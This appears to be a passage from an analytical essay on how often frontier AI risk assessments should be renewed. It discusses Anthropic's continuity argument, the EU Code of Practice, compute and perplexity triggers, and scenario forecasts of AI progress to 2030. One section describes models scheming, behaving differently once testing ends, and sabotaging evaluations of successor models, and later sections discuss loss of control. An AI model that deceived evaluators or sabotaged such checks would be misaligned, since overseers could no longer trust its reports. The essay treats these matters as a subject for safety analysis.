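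These conditions call for further review, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop using a model. One option suggested in the table is to repeat part of the alignment audit on the new model and treat the model as covered if the findings are no more worrying than those for Opus 4.6. Anthropic largely exempts small "patch" versions, which use less than 5% of the original's fine-tuning compute and which it has good reason to think will behave much the same.

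This is a reasonable way to avoid a full assessment for every minor update, but how well it protects depends on how quickly someone takes that second look. The table was about two months old when Claude Mythos Preview jumped above the earlier trend. Anthropic also added a caveat to its ratings as a whole about acceleration, the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. It found acceleration difficult to analyse and promised to keep assessing it.

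### Why one model's record can count for the next

Frequent assessments would take a great deal of work if each one had to start from nothing. In an appendix to the February report, Anthropic explains why it thinks it can carry some evidence forward. If development is gradual, with each generation similar to the last in design and scale, experience with one model is at least partial evidence about the next. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 differed moderately from its closest predecessor, Opus 4.5, and that the differences were small enough to rule out dramatic changes in capability or style of reasoning. It redacted some of the detail behind that judgement to protect its intellectual property.

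Much of the reassurance comes from the older model's weaknesses. When testers tried to provoke Opus 4.5 into scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, it was poor at doing so subtly. If Opus 4.6 is not a large jump in capability over Opus 4.5, it is very unlikely to be good enough to undermine all of Anthropic's tests without being caught.

Anthropic also checked whether its models behave differently after testing. A model that only pretended to behave well should act differently at least some of the time once it is confident that the test is over. Opus 4.5 was very widely used, and Anthropic thinks it would have heard about a good share of any serious incidents, even where it doesn't monitor use. It found no major change in behavior, which gave it some hope that the similarly trained Opus 4.6 would not change either.

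The older model's record also matters because Anthropic uses existing models to run and score parts of a new model's audit. If Opus 4.5 had secretly sabotaged these evaluations, their results for Opus 4.6 could not be trusted. Anthropic relies mainly on dozens of hours of human review to rule this out, and counts Opus 4.5's good behaviour in ordinary use as further evidence.

Anthropic concedes that this evidence cannot by itself rule out models that evade detection very consistently. A bigger problem is that evidence inherited from earlier models weakens with each release. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a conclusion about one model also holds for the next. After six releases with no new evidence, that chance falls to about 74%. Anthropic doesn't rely on inherited evidence alone, since it also wants an audit of any new model that many people will use. Still, because inherited evidence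 weakens, the continuity argument supports a short assessment period much better than a long one.

A large jump in capability would weaken several of these supports at once. The older model's clumsiness would no longer be evidence that the newer one is clumsy too, and Anthropic would be relying on weaker models to help examine a much stronger one. So if the claim of gradual progress fails, an assessor can't drop it and leave the rest of the argument unchanged.

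### What the EU Code of Practice requires companies to forecast

The European Union has turned several of these practices into formal commitments in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. It sets out what they must do about systemic risks, the large-scale risks that come from such models.

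The Code has no single time horizon, and its most demanding forecast has no end date. A company divides each of the main risks into tiers, defined mostly by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond its present model. It then has to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company has to write down that estimate, whether it is next month or eight years from now, along with its assumptions and uncertainties.

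This duty has no fixed time horizon, but the company has to estimate only when it will reach the next tier, so the forecast may not include a model that skips a tier. The company can give its estimate as a probability distribution, which would leave room for a small chance of a very early date, or as a simple range of dates, which can leave out the early date.

Two other duties have fixed periods. At least every twelve months after releasing a model, a company must review its whole safety framework, and in doing so consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next twelve months. Its report on each model must describe the techniques it intends to use to develop that model further over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ in capabilities and behaviour. It must update that report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the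 market. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, a more capable one will go on sale within a month, or the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

Like Anthropic's policy, the Code has no numerical safety margin. A company must choose one that suits the risk and allows for uncertainties such as improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out all of a model's abilities, and safeguards that people get around. It must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, so a company whose last assessment was too optimistic would have a reason to widen its margin.

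The Code also requires each company to list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and to update its report if one of them occurs. The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to do this unless the cause is a deliberate change to a model, in which case it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. This is stricter than Anthropic's table, under which meeting a condition leads only to more investigation.

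A company could argue that a sudden jump was not reasonably foreseeable. Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which favours action on serious risks before the science is complete. They conclude from it that companies should consider extrapolations of current research trends, but extrapolation doesn't help with a departure from the trend.

The duty to run lighter tests throughout a model's life is more useful here. The company chooses and justifies the trigger points for these tests, which can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or the computing power the model uses when answering. A company could therefore bring back the fourfold or sixfold triggers that have fallen out of use, and add a calendar trigger as well.

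OpenAI ties its assessments to decisions to deploy a model. Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, it assesses any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that its existing safeguards do not address. This includes minor updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, so in principle the framework covers a jump in a model that nobody considered a new generation. Unlike the Code, the framework has no fixed six-month renewal, so if OpenAI deploys nothing new, an old assessment can stand for as long as its premises hold.

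OpenAI also sets a higher threshold for acceleration than Anthropic does. Its most serious level for AI self-improvement can be reached if, for several months, AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the rate of progress. A company that waited for the fivefold rate could go through a long period of very fast progress without reaching the level, although OpenAI has a lower threshold that applies earlier.

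### Better algorithms can escape a compute trigger

Suppose a developer's rule is to run new tests after a fourfold increase in raw compute. If the developer then finds a training method that is ten times as efficient with compute, its next model could be far more capable without triggering a test.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that improvements in algorithms have been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A fixed trigger at that level would have missed them. Kaplan still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a developer would be unwise to stop tracking it.

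Outsiders quickly saw a problem for rules based on compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning and worried that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. One commenter replied that Kaplan's statement concerns most of the year's models, so the largest ones could have used more.

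The early frameworks addressed the objection, since their triggers used effective compute. A tenfold gain in efficiency raises effective compute tenfold, just as buying ten times as many chips does. The pretraining condition in the February Risk Report also refers to gains equivalent to a fivefold scale-up, whatever produced them. These gains are hard to measure. One natural measure is pretraining loss, which describes how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a new model reaches a loss that would have taken five times the computing power with the old method, its effective compute has grown fivefold.

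Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 to use this measure more widely. Under his proposal, as described in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), developers would jointly set limits for their models, using loss among other measures. They would promise to stay below each one until they had met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This would be a stronger trigger than one that only prompts a test, because it would also hold up development. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures to start the process, though he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

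Kaplan was replying to this proposal. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees problems with using it as a limit, most importantly that it does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, and a lower loss means better prediction.

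| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, yet the score rose by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had clearly the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. According to oaoage, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A developer who waited for the loss to fall before running new tests would have missed all of these gains. Anthropic's fivefold condition on reinforcement-learning episodes might have triggered tests that caught some of them, which is a good reason to have separate conditions for the two stages of training.

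Developers could also get around a limit on loss by manipulating the measurement. Kaplan points out that the mix of training data and the format of the test can change the measured loss. Larsen and colleagues add that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development.

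The incentive that a limit creates may be worse than the gaming. Companies that cannot lower their loss any further have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous route. The objection to compute triggers therefore applies here too, since any measure of one part of training encourages developers to look for gains in another.

Kaplan's alternative, in oaoage's summary, is to use several measures together, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others. In a separate document, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed to publish the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing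 power. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures.

A measure of overall capability would detect the effect of a better algorithm at any stage of training. But testers can measure capability only once a model exists, and by then the dangerous capability may already exist too. Compute and the number of training episodes are known in advance, though they reveal less. A developer who wants both early warning and broad coverage needs both kinds of trigger, with the earlier one set low enough to allow for efficiency gains not yet measured.

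The calendar is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right measure, but a fixed interval covers more progress when progress speeds up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses that OpenAI had published for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. On this measure, improvement that used to take six months now takes less than four weeks. Loss is not the same as capability, and the figures come from a single company, but an interval that seemed cautious in 2024 may be far too long in 2026.

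The remaining measure, the speed of AI research itself, is perhaps the most informative and the hardest to check from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a November 2026 Scripps News report, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In the same week as the Scripps report, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thought that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Anthropic had removed from that version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other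 developers move faster.

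## The case for describing several possible futures

A company can write a new risk assessment every three months, but a government planning power stations or training courses has to look years ahead, where forecasts of AI progress differ much more. Some public bodies therefore no longer choose one forecast, and instead describe slow progress, fast progress and one or two scenarios in between, and ask policymakers to prepare for all of them. Whether policymakers act on the fastest scenario depends partly on how likely they think it is, but these assessments mostly don't estimate its likelihood.

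### Four paths to 2030

The fullest example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second in a series that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It reviewed research published before December 2025, with guidance from over 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the European Union, nominated members of its advisory panel.

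Bengio and colleagues use four possible paths for AI up to 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on economic policy. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built the paths in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* from published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends.

| Path | AI in 2030 | What leads there | Historical parallel |
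|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs a lot of help | Present methods reach their limits, or investment falls | Passenger aircraft speeds after 1960 |
| Slows | A useful assistant for computer work that still can't learn new skills well | Scaling up brings smaller gains, and energy or data runs short | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
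| Continues | Does many digital jobs that might take a professional a month | Larger training runs and new algorithms keep paying off | Fifty years of ever-faster computer chips |
| Accelerates | Matches or beats people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals by itself | Breakthroughs, with AI doing more of the research | The cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The inputs to AI development don't show which path is right. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues think this could continue until about 2030. They put the possible growth by then at 125-fold in their summary and roughly 3,000-fold in the chapter itself, a difference of two years' growth at the fivefold rate. Better algorithms also make the same computing power go two to six times as far each year, which compounds to between 16-fold and about 1,300-fold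 over four years.

The case for a slowdown is largely about money and data. A leading training run already costs about $500 million in computing power, and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion, so companies will need enough revenue to cover it. Hobbs and colleagues add that training models to reason works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and some coding, and that the gains may not carry over to other tasks.

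The case for acceleration rests on AI's contribution to its own development. When Hobbs and colleagues were writing, AI systems had already found better algorithms for chip design and for training models. But trials of coding assistants gave conflicting results. Developers completed tasks 26% faster in one set of trials, while experienced developers worked about 20% slower in another. METR later found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of development, which makes the case for acceleration much stronger. The stalling path has proved wrong for 2026, although progress could still level off later.

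Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the four paths because the future is too uncertain, and Bengio and colleagues report little agreement among experts about which path is most likely. When Hobbs and colleagues asked their experts what they personally expected by 2030, the answers matched the "slows" and "continues" paths. Some of the same experts also thought that the accelerating path, or even superintelligence, was plausible by then.

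### How sudden the accelerating path is

Hobbs and colleagues give the paths some numbers by using METR's task-length measure, which had been doubling about every seven months for software tasks. The continuing path keeps to that rate. On the accelerating path, each doubling comes 10% faster than the last. If this means that each doubling takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, the first takes 7 months, the second 6.3 and the third about 5.7. The time needed for n doublings is then

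7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

On the continuing path, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about seven times in four years, reaching about 116 times its starting value. On the accelerating path, it doubles eleven times and reaches about 2,000 times its starting value. The accelerating path's formula can't hold for much longer than four years, because it implies infinitely many doublings within 70 months.

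In the first year, however, task length grows about 3.3-fold on one path and 3.4-fold on the other, a difference far too small for METR's tests to detect. Someone writing an assessment covering the next twelve months could use either path and reach the same conclusions.

The accelerating path is therefore a curve that steepens without jumping. A model two years ahead of the trend would be above all four curves. Hobbs and colleagues list breakthroughs among the possible causes of acceleration, but their calculation spreads the effect over many doublings. Bengio and colleagues warn of sudden leaps only in specific capabilities, such as adding large numbers, which can appear "even as overall performance improves steadily".

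Forecasters have estimated the probability of something close to the accelerating path. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which forecasters judged how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. On the accelerating path, according to the formula above, a two-year period starting shortly before the end of the third year would contain as many doublings as six years at the old rate.

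The same study also estimated the risk conditional on AI being able to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The estimate then rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, since the experts were already above that. Bengio and colleagues report these figures shortly before they describe the four paths, but they don't connect them to any path. Either 8% or 20% would be too high to call the accelerating path a tail scenario.

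### What the chapters on risks do with the paths

Bengio and colleagues call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", but they do little of it in their chapters on particular risks, where they mostly judge each danger by what AI could do in late 2025.

In the chapter on cyberattacks, for example, they report that one AI system found 77% of the weaknesses that the organisers of a competition had planted in real software, and that nobody had yet reported an attack that AI carried out alone. On biological weapons, they report that one model had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, and ask how much such a model would help a novice. These are reasonable ways to assess present risks, but a government can't learn from them what to expect if AI matches human experts at all cognitive work by 2030.

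Sometimes a report already contains the figures needed for a forecast. In the chapter on manipulation, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a tenfold increase in training compute made models about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. If that relationship held, their two estimates of the growth in compute by 2030 would imply gains of about 3.8 or 6.3 points. Policymakers might have found such a modest increase reassuring. The forecast would rely on one study's trend, but so do most extrapolations in the forecasting chapter.

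The accelerating path matters most for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Bengio and colleagues say that present systems lack the necessary abilities, particularly carrying out long plans without help. On the accelerating path, AI would be able to do this by 2030. Referring to the forecasting chapter, they note that automated AI research could bring such scenarios closer, but they don't work out how the danger would differ from one path to another.

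They come closest to doing so for jobs. The chapter on the labour market considers what would happen if AI surpassed people at nearly every task, which some economists think could greatly reduce wages and employment. It also compares a future in which AI agents become much more autonomous within a few years with one in which progress and adoption are slow. Bengio and colleagues give more attention to how the speed of progress would affect employment than to how it would affect the risk of losing control of AI, although some experts think losing control could end in human extinction.

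Part of the reason is probably that they set out to summarise existing research. Economists have published models of rapid automation, but there is less research on how an AI system might escape control in a fast-moving world. A summary of the evidence tends to cover events that haven't happened yet in the least detail, even when its authors think those events deserve attention.

An annual report can also become outdated before the next edition. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that the series began to include shorter updates between editions. These updates give readers new evidence sooner, but they don't change the 2030 date or show how likely each path is.

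### The UK's five scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five futures for officials to test their policies against. AI progress slows in two, continues in two, and accelerates in one, called "Take-Off". In that scenario, AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, and misaligned systems pose severe risks while competing developers neglect safety.

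The office chose its scenarios for variety. When it developed the first set in 2023, it took five uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that were implausible or incoherent, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13. The office published the result in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. It used the same general method for the new set, with six factors.

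It treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its work, but readers may supply one anyway. Someone who treats all the listed futures as equally likely will give fast progress one chance in five after reading the UK document and one in four after reading Hobbs and colleagues, only because the lists differ in length. Choosing which futures to list also takes some judgement about likelihood. Hobbs and colleagues include a path on which progress stalls, whereas AI still makes some progress in the slowest UK futures, and the office states as a key finding that AI capabilities "will continue to increase".

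The office also cites METR measurements that help to show which path the world has been on. The length of the software tasks that AI could complete about half the time grew from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase amounts to seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or about one every three months. Hobbs and colleagues based their continuing path on a doubling every seven months, which is less than half as fast. The individual measurements are uncertain, but even if errors of a factor of two at each end had exaggerated the growth, the doubling time would still be about four months. An official who started with no view about the five scenarios should by now take the faster ones more seriously.

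### Why AI ranks 30th in one list and 5th in another

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses three time horizons instead of describing several paths. The Forum asked people about the risks for 2026, 2028 and 2036. For 2026, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came eighth, with 4% of respondents choosing it as the top risk. In separate rankings, AI came 30th for the next two years and 5th for the next ten, the largest rise of any of the 33 risks.

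The simplest explanation is that respondents expect AI to do more harm as it becomes more capable and more people use it. They don't see every new technology this way, since the harms of other frontier technologies rise only from 33rd to 25th. Another possibility is that respondents count much of AI's near-term harm under other headings. AI can contribute to both misinformation and cyber insecurity, which came second and sixth on the two-year list.

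A rank also gives little information about the size or probability of a harm. Moving up 25 places could reflect a large increase in concern about AI, or a small one in a part of the list where the scores are close together. Some respondents may have thought there was a small chance of an AI catastrophe by 2028, but their answers would have little effect on an average that came mostly from people who were thinking of ordinary problems.

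The gap also depends on when people think powerful AI will arrive. A jump in capability could cause in 2027 many of the harms that respondents expected in the 2030s. A ministry working from the two-year list would then have AI near the bottom of its priorities. If a safeguard takes three years to build, the ministry needs to start while the risk appears only on the ten-year list.

| Exercise | Period | Treatment of AI | Sudden change | Probabilities |
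|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | To 2030 | Whole report, with four paths | Leaps in specific capabilities | None for the paths |
| Hobbs and colleagues | To 2030 | Four paths and variants, including superintelligence | A gradual shortening of doubling times | None |
| Government Office for Science | To 2030 | Five scenarios | "Take-Off", one of the five | Outside its scope |
| World Economic Forum | 2026, 2028 and 2036 | One of 33 risks | No separate entry from gradual harm | Rankings only |

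### Why leave out the probabilities

Experts disagree so much about AI that an average of their views may represent none of them. If half of a panel puts the chance of rapid progress at 2% and the other half at 40%, the average is 21%, which nobody on the panel estimated. A policymaker who sees only the average won't know that the panel is split, or that it might be worth finding out why.

Asking more experts won't remove all of the uncertainty, either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, found that disagreement between the experts explained only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and the other half was each expert's own uncertainty.

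The Government Office for Science has a more basic objection. It distinguishes risk, to which people can attach probabilities, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. In its view, more data and better calculations don't resolve deep uncertainty. A made-up probability could then do harm, because people would copy it into budgets and speeches without the caveats.

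The scenarios also overlap, which makes assigning probabilities awkward even in principle, because probabilities add up to 100% only if exactly one of the outcomes can happen. The UK office expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. That future doesn't clearly belong to either the accelerating path or the stalling one.

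Officials can also use scenarios without knowing how likely they are. They can check how a policy would perform in each one, and change it if it fails badly in any. If a plan for unemployment benefits works in four of the futures but collapses in the fifth, they can try to fix that weakness. Planners in business, defence and climate science have long used scenarios this way.

The last defence is that governments that disagree about AI may all accept a list of plausible futures, whereas a single forecast would start an argument. But the International AI Safety Report doesn't formally need their assent. The nominees on its panel gave only technical feedback, the writers had full discretion over the content, and a disclaimer says the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The OECD paper carries a similar disclaimer. Bengio and colleagues want governments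 to use their work as a common baseline, which is a reason for tact, but they could have published probabilities under their own names.

### How a path without a weight gets lost

The accelerating path has very little influence on the rest of the International AI Safety Report. Without it, the chapters on cyberattacks and biological weapons could stay almost exactly as they are, and the chapter on loss of control would lose little more than a cross-reference. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and give no overall risk rating, so they may reasonably leave readers to weigh the possible futures, but readers have less information for this than the writers had.

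Suppose a ministry can spend £10 million on a precaution that is useful only in the Take-Off scenario, where it would prevent £1 billion of damage. On a simple calculation, the precaution is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 1%. An official who turns it down without mentioning probability is still acting as though the chance were below 1%. If the scenario document gives no probability, each official uses their own unstated estimate, which nobody can check.

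The same example weakens the argument from disagreement. Some forecasters may put the chance at 8% and others at 20%, but both estimates are far above the 1% threshold, so both groups should buy the precaution. A rough range is often enough for a decision, but a policymaker has good reason to hesitate when the threshold falls inside the range.

Testing a policy against every scenario doesn't avoid the problem, because no policy does well in all of them at a price people will pay. Officials will soon run out of money if they must fix every weakness they find. If they can choose which to fix, they will probably ignore the weaknesses that appear in the strangest scenario.

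### What the expert panel's numbers mean

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows that experts are willing to assign probabilities to different speeds of AI progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports average forecasts for 2030 of 23% for a rapid-progress scenario and 28% for a slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

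These figures come from asking experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) quotes the question. The Institute presented the answers as probabilities, but an expert who was certain about the future and expected colleagues to disagree about how to describe it could still have answered 23%.

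The difference can be large. Let p be the chance of rapid progress. Suppose that a share a of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and a share b would choose it even if it didn't. An expert's answer should then be

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If the panel would always judge correctly, a is 1 and b is 0, so an answer of 23% means a 23% chance of rapid progress. If 10% of the panel would judge wrongly whether or not rapid progress had occurred, the same answer means a chance of about 16%, and if 20% would, it means only 5%. The true chance could also be higher than 23%. If only 60% would recognise rapid progress when it had occurred, and nobody would report it when it hadn't, the same answer would mean a chance of 38%.

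These percentages are still more useful than no numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% with slow progress, 0.5% with moderate progress and 5% with rapid progress. With weights of 28%, 49% and 23%, the overall chance is about 1.4%, and the rapid scenario accounts for four-fifths of it. If the weight on rapid progress falls to 5% and the other two keep their proportions, the overall chance is about 0.6%, and the rapid scenario still accounts for more than two-fifths. Anyone who accepted these chances of catastrophe would want to prepare for rapid progress, whichever weight was right.

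Assessors can also collect estimates of harm under each scenario. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about events that included a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. For many questions, it asked them to assume a particular course of AI progress. An assessor can combine such answers with weights for the scenarios, as in the invented example, and replace either set of numbers when a better one is available.

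Smaller groups have done similar work. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, wrote four scenarios for 2030 and held a workshop of about 20 people to forecast from them. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus and FLI rated the resilience of their forecasts as low to moderate. Publishing a weak estimate with such a rating is sensible because it helps officials decide how far to rely on the estimate.

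Such forecasts may still be inaccurate. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published a solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. One early success doesn't refute a forecast of 60%, but an expert who spread that chance over the 15 years to 2040 would have put little of it on the first year. Murphy and colleagues also found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

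The Forecasting Research Institute has since also asked when a rapid-progress scenario would arrive. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes this survey, along with questions about artificial general intelligence and METR's task-length measure. Dates suit risk assessment better than a single question about 2030, because an assessor can use them to work out the chance that rapid progress will begin within any given assessment period.

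The three-way question also fails to separate forecasts at the fast end. Panelists had to choose the nearest match, so an expert who expected superintelligence by 2030 could only answer "rapid", just like one who expected AI to cure some cancers and write good novels. The 23% therefore covers futures that differ enormously in how dangerous they are, with no separate figure for the worst of them. *A major flaw* makes a similar complaint about the slow end, arguing that even the slowest scenario describes very fast progress.

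## The case that fixed horizons leave out the worst scenarios

A risk assessment can be sound at every step and still give too low an answer if it assumes that AI progress will stay on trend. In statistics, calculating a risk under an assumption like this is called conditioning. Critics of fixed assessment periods can accept everything an assessor writes about smooth progress. They object that the resulting figure covers only part of the risk, and that readers mistake it for the total.

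### The arithmetic of a missing case

The whole risk is a weighted sum of two cases:

total risk = P(smooth) × risk if smooth + P(jump) × risk if jump

A jump here means a jump over time within the assessment period, whatever happens to inputs. In an invented example, the chance of a jump is 5%. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if progress is smooth and 10% if there is a jump. The total is then

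0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.095% + 0.5% = 0.595%.

The jump has a 5% chance of happening, but it accounts for more than four-fifths of the total risk. An assessor who considered only smooth progress would report a risk of 0.1%, about a sixth of the total.

The formula follows *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which examines what happens when a scientific argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the real chance of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Putting the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand is generous to the report, since hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug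 doses wrong.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. They reply that when the reported risk is extremely small, almost any other figure is larger. The correction therefore matters a great deal for an assessment that concludes the risk is "very low", but hardly at all for one that already puts it at 10%.

Nobody knows either of the two numbers that describe the jump, so the table varies both and keeps the risk under smooth progress at 0.1%.

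| Chance of a jump over time | Total if the risk after a jump is 1% | Total if it is 10% | Total if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109% | 0.199% | 0.399% |
| 5% | 0.145% | 0.595% | 1.595% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 2.08% | 6.08% |

The largest total is 56 times the smallest, so nobody knows enough to publish 0.595% as a finding. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that put the chance of six years' progress in two at 8% and 20%, which gives a rough idea of the first number over a few years. There is nothing comparable for the second, which depends on the safeguards in place at the time. Even so, in six of the nine cases the total is more than twice the figure for smooth progress.

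The philosopher Huw Price thinks such rough numbers are unavoidable. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. Price argues that doing nothing is also a choice, so someone has to decide, and they have only imprecise expert judgement to rely on.

The arithmetic also shows that shortening the assessment period neither causes the error nor fixes it. Suppose the invented figures cover five years, with the danger spread evenly, and ten six-month assessments replace the single long one. Each would report only the risk under smooth progress, about 0.01%, when the total risk for those six months was about 0.06%. These figures are smaller than the five-year ones, but each report still leaves out five-sixths of the risk.

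### How a scenario falls between two periods

Dividing an assessment into periods can also leave a scenario without useful analysis in any of them. Suppose an assessment has a near-term part for the next six months and a long-term part for the years to 2035, and its authors expect AI that can run a research laboratory by itself in about 2030. The near-term writers leave it out because 2030 is too far away. The long-term writers mention it briefly but defer the details because nobody knows how such a system would work. Both decisions are easy to defend, but if the system arrives in month five, neither part will contain useful guidance.

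In practice, assessments can leave out sudden jumps in capability. Google DeepMind's safety plan defers the new risks of superintelligence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, from 16 February to 16 March. That window is sensible for finding out what agents could do at the time. But if a system far beyond the trend appeared in June, an assessor who relied on these two documents alone would have little information about it.

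Assessments can avoid this common failing, since two adjoining periods leave no dates uncovered. Risk gets left out when authors assign a scenario only to its most likely date and forget that it could happen at others. If they spread its probability across the possible dates instead, each period gets its share. For example, they might give the self-running laboratory a 2% chance of arriving within six months, a 58% chance of arriving between then and 2035, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. If an early arrival carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the near-term part would have to include 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. That is twice the whole risk under smooth progress in the first example, and authors could include it without new evidence.

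Risk assessments with fixed horizons often leave out the worst scenarios, probably because drafters have to support what they write. If the horizon ends in June, a reviewer will ask for evidence that an event with a 2% chance could happen by then, and any such evidence will look weak next to the test results for existing models.

### How AI research could speed itself up

The most common explanation for how AI capability could jump over time is AI that does AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, use "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They estimate that once AI does research at expert level and costs about as much to run as it does today, one leading developer could run the equivalent of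 at least millions of top human researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. The AI workforce would improve AI, which would enlarge the workforce again.

Critics who rely on this mechanism don't need to show that approximate continuity is false, because it allows for jumps in capability over time, and an assessment that is valid for six months depends on what happens during those months.

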